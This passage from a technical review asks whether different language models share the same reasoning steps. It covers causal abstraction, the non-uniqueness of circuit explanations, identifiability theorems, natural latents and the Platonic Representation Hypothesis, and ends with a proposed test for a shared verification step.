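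Networks that answer equally well can also fail this test. When every word in the training data always had the same role, the transformers solved familiar kinds of problems almost perfectly but hardly ever switched. With only 100 words, they switched in 5% of cases when there were two rules and in 95% when there were ten. Li and Webb conclude that varied data matters more than the network's design. Large language models learn from extremely varied text, which is a reason to expect many of them to represent such rules abstractly, even if they apply them in different ways.

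### Does the same name mean the same step?

Each list of steps depends on choices that researchers or labelling models made:

| Study | Source of the categories | Number | Who named them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargupta and colleagues | Research on human thought | 28 | The researchers |
| *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* | Habits specified by the researchers | 4 | The researchers |
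| Lei and colleagues | Steps in successful attempts | Up to 5 per task | The model under study |
| Lippl and colleagues | Clusters of token activations | 50 | The researchers and GPT-4o |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Features of sentence activations | 5–15 | A language model |

A search for 28 human elements can show which of them a model uses, but it will miss any step that people have no name for. Methods that start from activations avoid this problem when they form the groups, but not when they name them. GPT-4o had to describe the "algorithmic role" of each cluster's tokens in at most ten words. This encourages an answer that sounds like a step even when the cluster has no such role. When a language model later sorted 46 clusters, it put 8 of them into groups for punctuation, identifiers and similar patterns.

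In AlgoTrace, GPT-4o gave three separate clusters from a single model the same label, "Edge weights in path calculations". It described the cluster that the researchers call "nearest neighbour" as selecting the best path based on edge weights, which could equally describe a different method, such as comparing complete routes. If such labels do not reliably distinguish clusters in one model, matching labels are weak evidence that clusters in two models are the same.

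The groups can be fairly stable. Venhoff and colleagues repeated their sorting five times for one model with different random seeds, and on average 93.3% of the categories matched between runs. For that model, 14 of the 15 machine-written names agreed with human-written names. Lippl and colleagues found that similarities between solutions hardly changed when they used 100 clusters instead of 50. These checks suggest that the categories are not random, but none compares a category in one model with the category of the same name in a separately trained model.

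A name like "verification" also describes what a step is for, not how the model does it. Adding up the distances of a route again and substituting a solution back into an equation are both verification, but they need different calculations. A model can even write that it is checking something without checking it. People who read some of the traces that Kargupta and colleagues collected found that models often tried to identify contradictions but failed to recognise them or respond effectively.

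Researchers could detect this problem by planting a mistake, but not by counting verification words. For example, they could change one distance in a half-finished route calculation and see whether the verification vector makes a model more likely to find the error. If it did so in several models, and for errors in algebra as well as in routes, that would be better evidence of a shared step than a shared label is. They would still need to trace the activations to learn whether the models find the error in the same way.

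## What conditions would make a reasoning primitive the same in every model?

No known condition makes a reasoning primitive the same in every model. Some theorems guarantee that models agree on the vector they compute at the last layer, or on the variables they use to explain their data, but these theorems don't cover the steps of a computation. Evidence for a shared step therefore has to come from experiments, and the results depend on the rules researchers choose for deciding whether a network implements an algorithm. If those rules are loose enough, researchers can find almost any algorithm in almost any network.

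### When an algorithm describes a network

The usual standard is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each variable in the algorithm matches some part of the network's activations, so that changing the variable has the same effect on the answer as changing those activations.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of prompt as Schiffman, in which a model has to name the person who receives something. If the prompt names Juana and then Kristi, and Kristi gives away a mango, the next word should be "Juana". A simple algorithm for this uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name.

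We can test whether a network works this way with another prompt, in which Tom and Ann appear in that order and Tom does the giving. Copying the variable from the Tom and Ann prompt into the first prompt changes its value from "second" to "first", so the algorithm now answers "Kristi". If the network works the same way, copying the matching activations should make it answer "Kristi" too. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network does what the algorithm predicts.

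The variable may not be stored in particular neurons, so researchers look for it in new coordinates. They use a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, to rewrite an activation vector h as φ(h). They replace the values in the coordinates that hold the variable, then apply φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into activations. The simplest useful maps are rotations, the changes of coordinates that Elhage and colleagues thought any comparison should ignore.

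### One network, many algorithms

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether a network has only one explanation of this kind. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the inputs are 1 and 0 or 0 and 1.

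The network was small enough to test every possible circuit. Méloux and colleagues found 85 that gave perfect answers on their own. They could interpret each circuit's neurons as logic operations in about 536 ways on average, which makes 45,543 explanations in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for each one in the activations. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

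Some of these explanations differ only in which neurons carry out an operation. XOR also has only four possible pairs of inputs, so it is easy to fit and leaves the intermediate steps largely unconstrained. But the number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that starts from algorithms. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

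By contrast, networks trained to compute several logic operations at once had fewer explanations for each operation, although the decline levelled off after four operations.

Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Physicists, for instance, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Having more than one valid explanation is a bigger problem when comparing models. If researchers find algorithm A in one network and algorithm B in another, but each network also fits the other's algorithm, they have not found a difference. Finding A in both networks is also weak evidence of a shared method unless the researchers have ruled out B.

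### Why the map needs limits

Sutter and colleagues proved more generally that any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, provided that the alignment map can be as complicated as necessary. They assume that no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, and that at every layer some activations lead to each possible answer. They also make two technical assumptions, about the set of inputs and about how the algorithm's variables fit into the layers.

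This happens because a complicated map can itself carry out the algorithm. Each input produces distinct activations, so the map can in effect identify the input, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and output activations that make the network give that answer.

They also tested flexible maps on networks that could not do the task. In the test with two names, they used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest sizes learned the task. Yet the flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on swaps even in untrained models with random weights.

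One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps fitted the algorithm well only late in training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own accuracy. But this restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do. Sutter and colleagues cite other evidence that some concepts are not represented linearly. They also found that linear maps sometimes predicted the results of swaps more accurately than the model performed the task, so even a linear map may supply some of the answer.

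Another reply is to test the map on new inputs, which should distinguish a map that has found the variable from one that has only memorised which activations belong to which names. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low.

Researchers could also measure how complicated the map has to be to fit the model. Early in training, only the most complicated maps tested fitted the 410-million-parameter model perfectly, but by the end much simpler ones did too. Researchers could therefore report accuracy for maps of increasing complexity, alongside the same figures for an untrained network.

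These replies address maps that do too much of the computation, but they don't make the explanation unique. Méloux and colleagues used about the simplest map possible, dividing each neuron's activity into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1, and still found more than one explanation for a circuit. Training on more tasks reduced the number of explanations in their experiments.

### A theorem about the last layer

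The best-known positive result concerns the final vector, from which a language model predicts the next token. The last layer turns a text x into a vector f(x). Every possible next token y also has a vector g(y), and the model gives it the probability

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that the probabilities determine f(x) almost completely. Suppose two models use vectors of the same length M and always give every token the same probability. If their token vectors are varied enough, there is one invertible matrix A such that

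f₁(x) = A f₂(x) for every text x.

To prove this, compare the probabilities of two tokens, a and b. Dividing one by the other cancels the sum, and taking logarithms removes the exponentials. Since the models give equal probabilities,

(g₁(a) − g₁(b)) · f₁(x) = (g₂(a) − g₂(b)) · f₂(x).

Now choose M pairs of tokens. Write the differences between their vectors as the columns of a matrix L₁ for one model and L₂ for the other. The M equations become

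L₁ᵀ f₁(x) = L₂ᵀ f₂(x).

The token vectors are varied enough if some choice of pairs makes both matrices invertible. Then f₁(x) = (L₁ᵀ)⁻¹L₂ᵀ f₂(x). The matrix in front of f₂(x) doesn't depend on the text, so it is the A we wanted.

With M = 1 and only two tokens, "yes" and "no", the proof is simple arithmetic. Suppose the token vectors differ by 2 in the first model and by 4 in the second. If the log-odds of "yes" are 3 in both models for some question, the final vector must be 1.5 in the first model and 0.75 in the second. The first model's final vector is twice the second's for every question.

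A model needs at least M + 1 tokens to meet the condition. GPT-2 has about 50,000, far more than it needs, since its smallest version uses vectors of 768 numbers (M = 768). Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2 and found that the models' last layers were more closely related by linear maps than their earlier layers. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to these models, because their vectors have different lengths and their probabilities are not identical, but the result suggests that something similar holds approximately.

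The matrix A can still be any invertible matrix, so the theorem doesn't match individual directions in one model to individual directions in the other. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) proposes to remove some of this freedom with independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values vary independently. When the remaining differences are a rigid change such as a rotation, the method approximately determines the directions, except for their order and sign.

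### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem gives little information about how either model reaches its answer. The proof works backwards from the output probabilities, so the final vector is in effect the same information in different coordinates. If one model adds 36 and 59 by carrying and another combines a size estimate with a last digit, they can still give every possible answer the same probability. Their last layers would then match despite the different methods. A shared primitive would have to appear in the earlier layers, where identifiability is still an open problem according to *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025).

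Real models also never agree exactly, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that near agreement is not enough. They construct two models whose final vectors are not related by any linear map. Then they lengthen the token vectors, which makes both models more and more certain of the same answers:

| Length of the token vectors | Divergence between the models' probabilities | Linear similarity of the final vectors (0 to 1) |
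|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which weights each answer by its probability, so very unlikely answers hardly count. But the proof for the last layer uses the ratios between the probabilities of all the answers, even very unlikely ones. Suppose two models both assign almost all the probability to "cat" for a picture. One might give "dog" a thousand times the probability of "truck", and the other might do the reverse. The divergence between the models is tiny, but their vectors for the picture can be quite different.

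Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers with only two numbers in the final vector. In one, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another, they lay between cars and horses. The two performed equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the linear similarity of their vectors was only 0.55. Their probabilities also differed, with a divergence of about 1.1, so the example shows that equal performance does not guarantee similar vectors, which is a weaker claim than the theorem's. Each of the ten kinds of image also has few neighbours in a two-dimensional space, so this sort of rearrangement may matter less in larger models.

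A stricter measure does work. It compares log-probabilities, so unlikely answers count as well. If two models are within ε of each other on this measure, the dissimilarity of their final vectors is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of entries in each vector. Dissimilarity is normally between 0 and 1, so the bound is useful only if ε is below 1/(2M), or about 0.00012 for vectors of 4,096 numbers. The image classifiers were too far apart for the bound to apply. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks came closer to each other on this measure and had more similar vectors.

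### Variables that any explanation must contain

A perfect match between two models doesn't show that either has recovered the variables that produced the data. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) treats recovering those variables as a separate, stronger result. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, instead ask what conditions a variable must meet for every good model of the data to contain it.

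Imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and make the same predictions about them. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, meaning one that the agent does not observe directly. Wentworth and Lorell use two conditions:

- A variable Λ satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known.
- A variable Λ′ satisfies redundancy if X₁ alone is enough to work it out, and so is X₂ alone.

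A natural latent, such as the temperature of a gas in a sealed container, satisfies both conditions. One can measure the temperature in any part of the gas, and once it is known, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one part give almost no information about those in a distant part.

The central theorem is that any variable Λ that satisfies mediation determines every variable Λ′ that satisfies redundancy. The exact version has a short proof. By redundancy, Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given any value of Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. So Λ′ has only one possible value for each value of Λ.

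If Alice uses a natural latent, any variable Bob uses that satisfies mediation will therefore determine hers. No weaker condition guarantees this, because Bob could use all of X₁, which trivially accounts for its own connection with X₂, or all of X₂. So X₁ and X₂ must each determine Alice's variable on their own, which is the redundancy condition.

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose bias, its probability of heads, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Carol flips it in two batches of 1,000. The bias satisfies mediation, because someone who knows it learns nothing more about one batch from the other. Either batch is usually enough to tell which side comes up more often. If the bias is 0.7, the batches might have 712 and 689 heads, and either count shows that heads is more common. The two batches are likely to have different majorities only if the bias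 is very close to one half.

This makes the more common side approximately redundant. We can measure the error by the entropy that remains after seeing the other batch, which averages 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. A rough estimate gives nearly the same number. Each batch determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the side is seriously in doubt only for biases from about 0.47 to 0.53. These make up 6% of the possible range and each leaves about one bit of doubt, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

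In the approximate version of the theorem, the redundancy error counts twice, so any variable that fully explains the connection between the batches must determine the more common side to within about 0.12 bits. Bob might describe the coin by its odds, such as 7 to 3, or keep the record of the first batch. Either way, Alice can work out from his variable which side is more common.

In a similar example with a die, Wentworth and Lorell treat the bias itself as an approximate natural latent. The agents can count on sharing this concept only to the precision that each batch of data allows. For a nearly fair coin, the share of heads in 1,000 flips has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so two batches will usually give different estimates of the bias to the nearest point.

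The conditions can also fail for a variable that seems basic to reasoning, such as "the answer is wrong." Suppose a model's answer to 36 + 59 gets two separate checks, one of its last digit and one of its rough size. An answer of 105 passes the first check but fails the second, and 96 does the reverse. Neither check alone determines whether the answer is wrong, so this variable is not redundant across the two checks, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that another model's variables determine it.

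Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to use natural latents where they exist, since a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between two parts of the data and the largest that can be recovered from either part alone. They offer this as an intuition, not a theorem. Their results apply to variables and not to procedures, so two models could both represent the bias of a coin but estimate it in different ways.

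### Do more capable models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a bolder claim that as networks become more capable, their representations become more alike, even when one processes images and the other text. They suggested that this happens because the networks are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) lists the causes that earlier papers had suggested for this convergence: shared training data, scale and similar training objectives.

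One argument for convergence is that each additional task rules out some solutions, so a model that has to do many tasks has fewer ways to do them all. A preference for simple solutions, which many training methods encourage, would narrow the choice further. The XOR experiments fit this argument on a tiny scale, since networks trained on more tasks had fewer explanations. But more than one solution may still remain.

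The main evidence for the hypothesis comes from comparing which items two models represent as similar. In one measure, researchers take a set of captioned images and find each image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and each caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. With 1,024 image-caption pairs, two unrelated models would score about 1%. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses the similarities between all pairs of items, not just the nearest ones.

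Gröger and colleagues argue that raw scores flatter large models. Chance similarity on CKA grows with the length of the vectors. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both effects, they shuffle the captions many times, find the best score after each shuffle, and set a threshold c that chance seldom exceeds. A raw score s above the threshold becomes

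(s − c) / (1 − c).

A score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, for example, becomes 0.125.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them or on the overall arrangement. However, the corrected CKA correlation is still well above zero. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that the link between performance and similarity is limited to neighbour overlap.

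In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison varies two things at once, because the overlap of neighbours is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore added a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that connects all the items, known as a minimum spanning tree, and counted how many links two models share. This overlap also grew with capability. The trend weakened for both the trees and the nearest neighbours when they also required the shared links to have similar lengths.

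A month later, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that the tree-based global measure mostly repeated the local one. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and such links made up about 88% of those that the models shared.

Shi and colleagues also question the correction. For the LLaMA-1 models, it changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop using features of each model alone, without comparing models. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching layers, the trend in the corrected CKA kept its original direction. They conclude that whether the overall arrangement converges remains an open question.

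The evidence from neighbours is weaker in larger tests. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) used much larger sets of images and captions, up to 15 million in some examples, and found that the overlap between models' nearest neighbours collapsed. With more items to choose from, each model found a closer match, but the two models no longer chose the same one. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this drop to the number of items. The ten nearest items among a million are much closer than the ten nearest among a thousand, so models have to agree on much finer distinctions to pick the same ones. The overlap stayed almost stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of items.

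Models therefore seem to represent roughly the same things as similar, which is much less than sharing a reasoning step. Two models might both represent "36 + 59" and "37 + 58" similarly because both sums are 95, but this would not show how either model adds.

### A specification for a shared primitive

The theorems and the counterexamples suggest what a claim that several models share a primitive should specify:

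1. The level of description, as a short program with named variables.
2. The changes of coordinates that researchers may use to find these variables in each model.
3. The interventions that must have the same effect on every model as on the program.
4. The new problems on which the program must still predict what the models do.
5. A search that finds the variables in each model without being told what to look for.

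"Verify the result" is a good candidate to try this on, because the name covers several different calculations. Suppose the proposed primitive is the check that puts a solution back into an equation:

```
value = left side of the equation, with the proposed x put in
wrong = (value is not equal to the right side)
next  = "solve again" if wrong, otherwise "give the answer"
```

Substituting a proposed solution of 4 into 3x + 5 = 20 gives 17 on the left side instead of 20, so the program solves the equation again. The description doesn't specify which attention heads or layers carry out these steps, so models may differ in those. But a model that verifies its result by solving the equation a second time and comparing the two solutions would not have this primitive.

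Researchers might allow each model one linear map for the coordinates, at whichever layer works best, and keep it fixed after fitting. They should also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of each model. If the program fits the untrained copy just as well, the fit comes from the map rather than from anything the model learned.

The simplest intervention is to copy the activations for "wrong" from a run in which the proposed solution is the correct one, 5, into the run with 4. The model should then accept 4. But this would also work if the model had only a general signal of doubt, so the researchers should intervene on "value" as well.

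For the equation 2x + 9 = 17, a proposed solution of 5 is wrong because it makes the left side 19. Suppose the 19 is replaced with the 17 from the first equation, where 17 was the left-side value for a wrong solution. The program predicts that the model will now accept 5, because 17 matches the right side of the new equation. If the copied information were instead a signal that the solution was wrong, the model would reject 5.

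The new problems should differ from those used to fit the map in more than their numbers. If the map was fitted to equations in x, the researchers could use other letters, then quadratic equations. The researchers should also predict the models' mistakes. A model that compares only last digits would accept x = 15 for the original equation, because 50 and 20 both end in 0, while a model that runs the full program would not. If a model misreads a word problem and writes down the wrong equation, even the full program would miss the mistake.

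The search without labels matters because researchers who already have a program in mind can often make it fit. They should run the same search on each model separately before comparing the results, as Schiffman did when looking for algorithmic cores. They could then convert the activations for "wrong" from one model to another, as one would to test whether AlgoTrace's vectors transfer, and check whether the second model solves the equation again.

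Even after all this, a different program might fit equally well, as it did for XOR. The researchers should therefore test alternative programs, such as one that solves the equation twice, on problems where their predictions differ. They should also decide in advance how much agreement is enough. The agreement between two copies of the same model trained with different random seeds would be a sensible upper limit, since models from different companies are unlikely to agree more than that.

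Finally, the claim has to specify which models it covers. Some models rarely check their work, so no form of verification can be present in every model. A more reasonable claim would cover only models that reject at least 90% of wrong solutions to such equations. A single model that meets that threshold without substituting the solution into the equation would refute this claim, though no number of successful tests would prove it.
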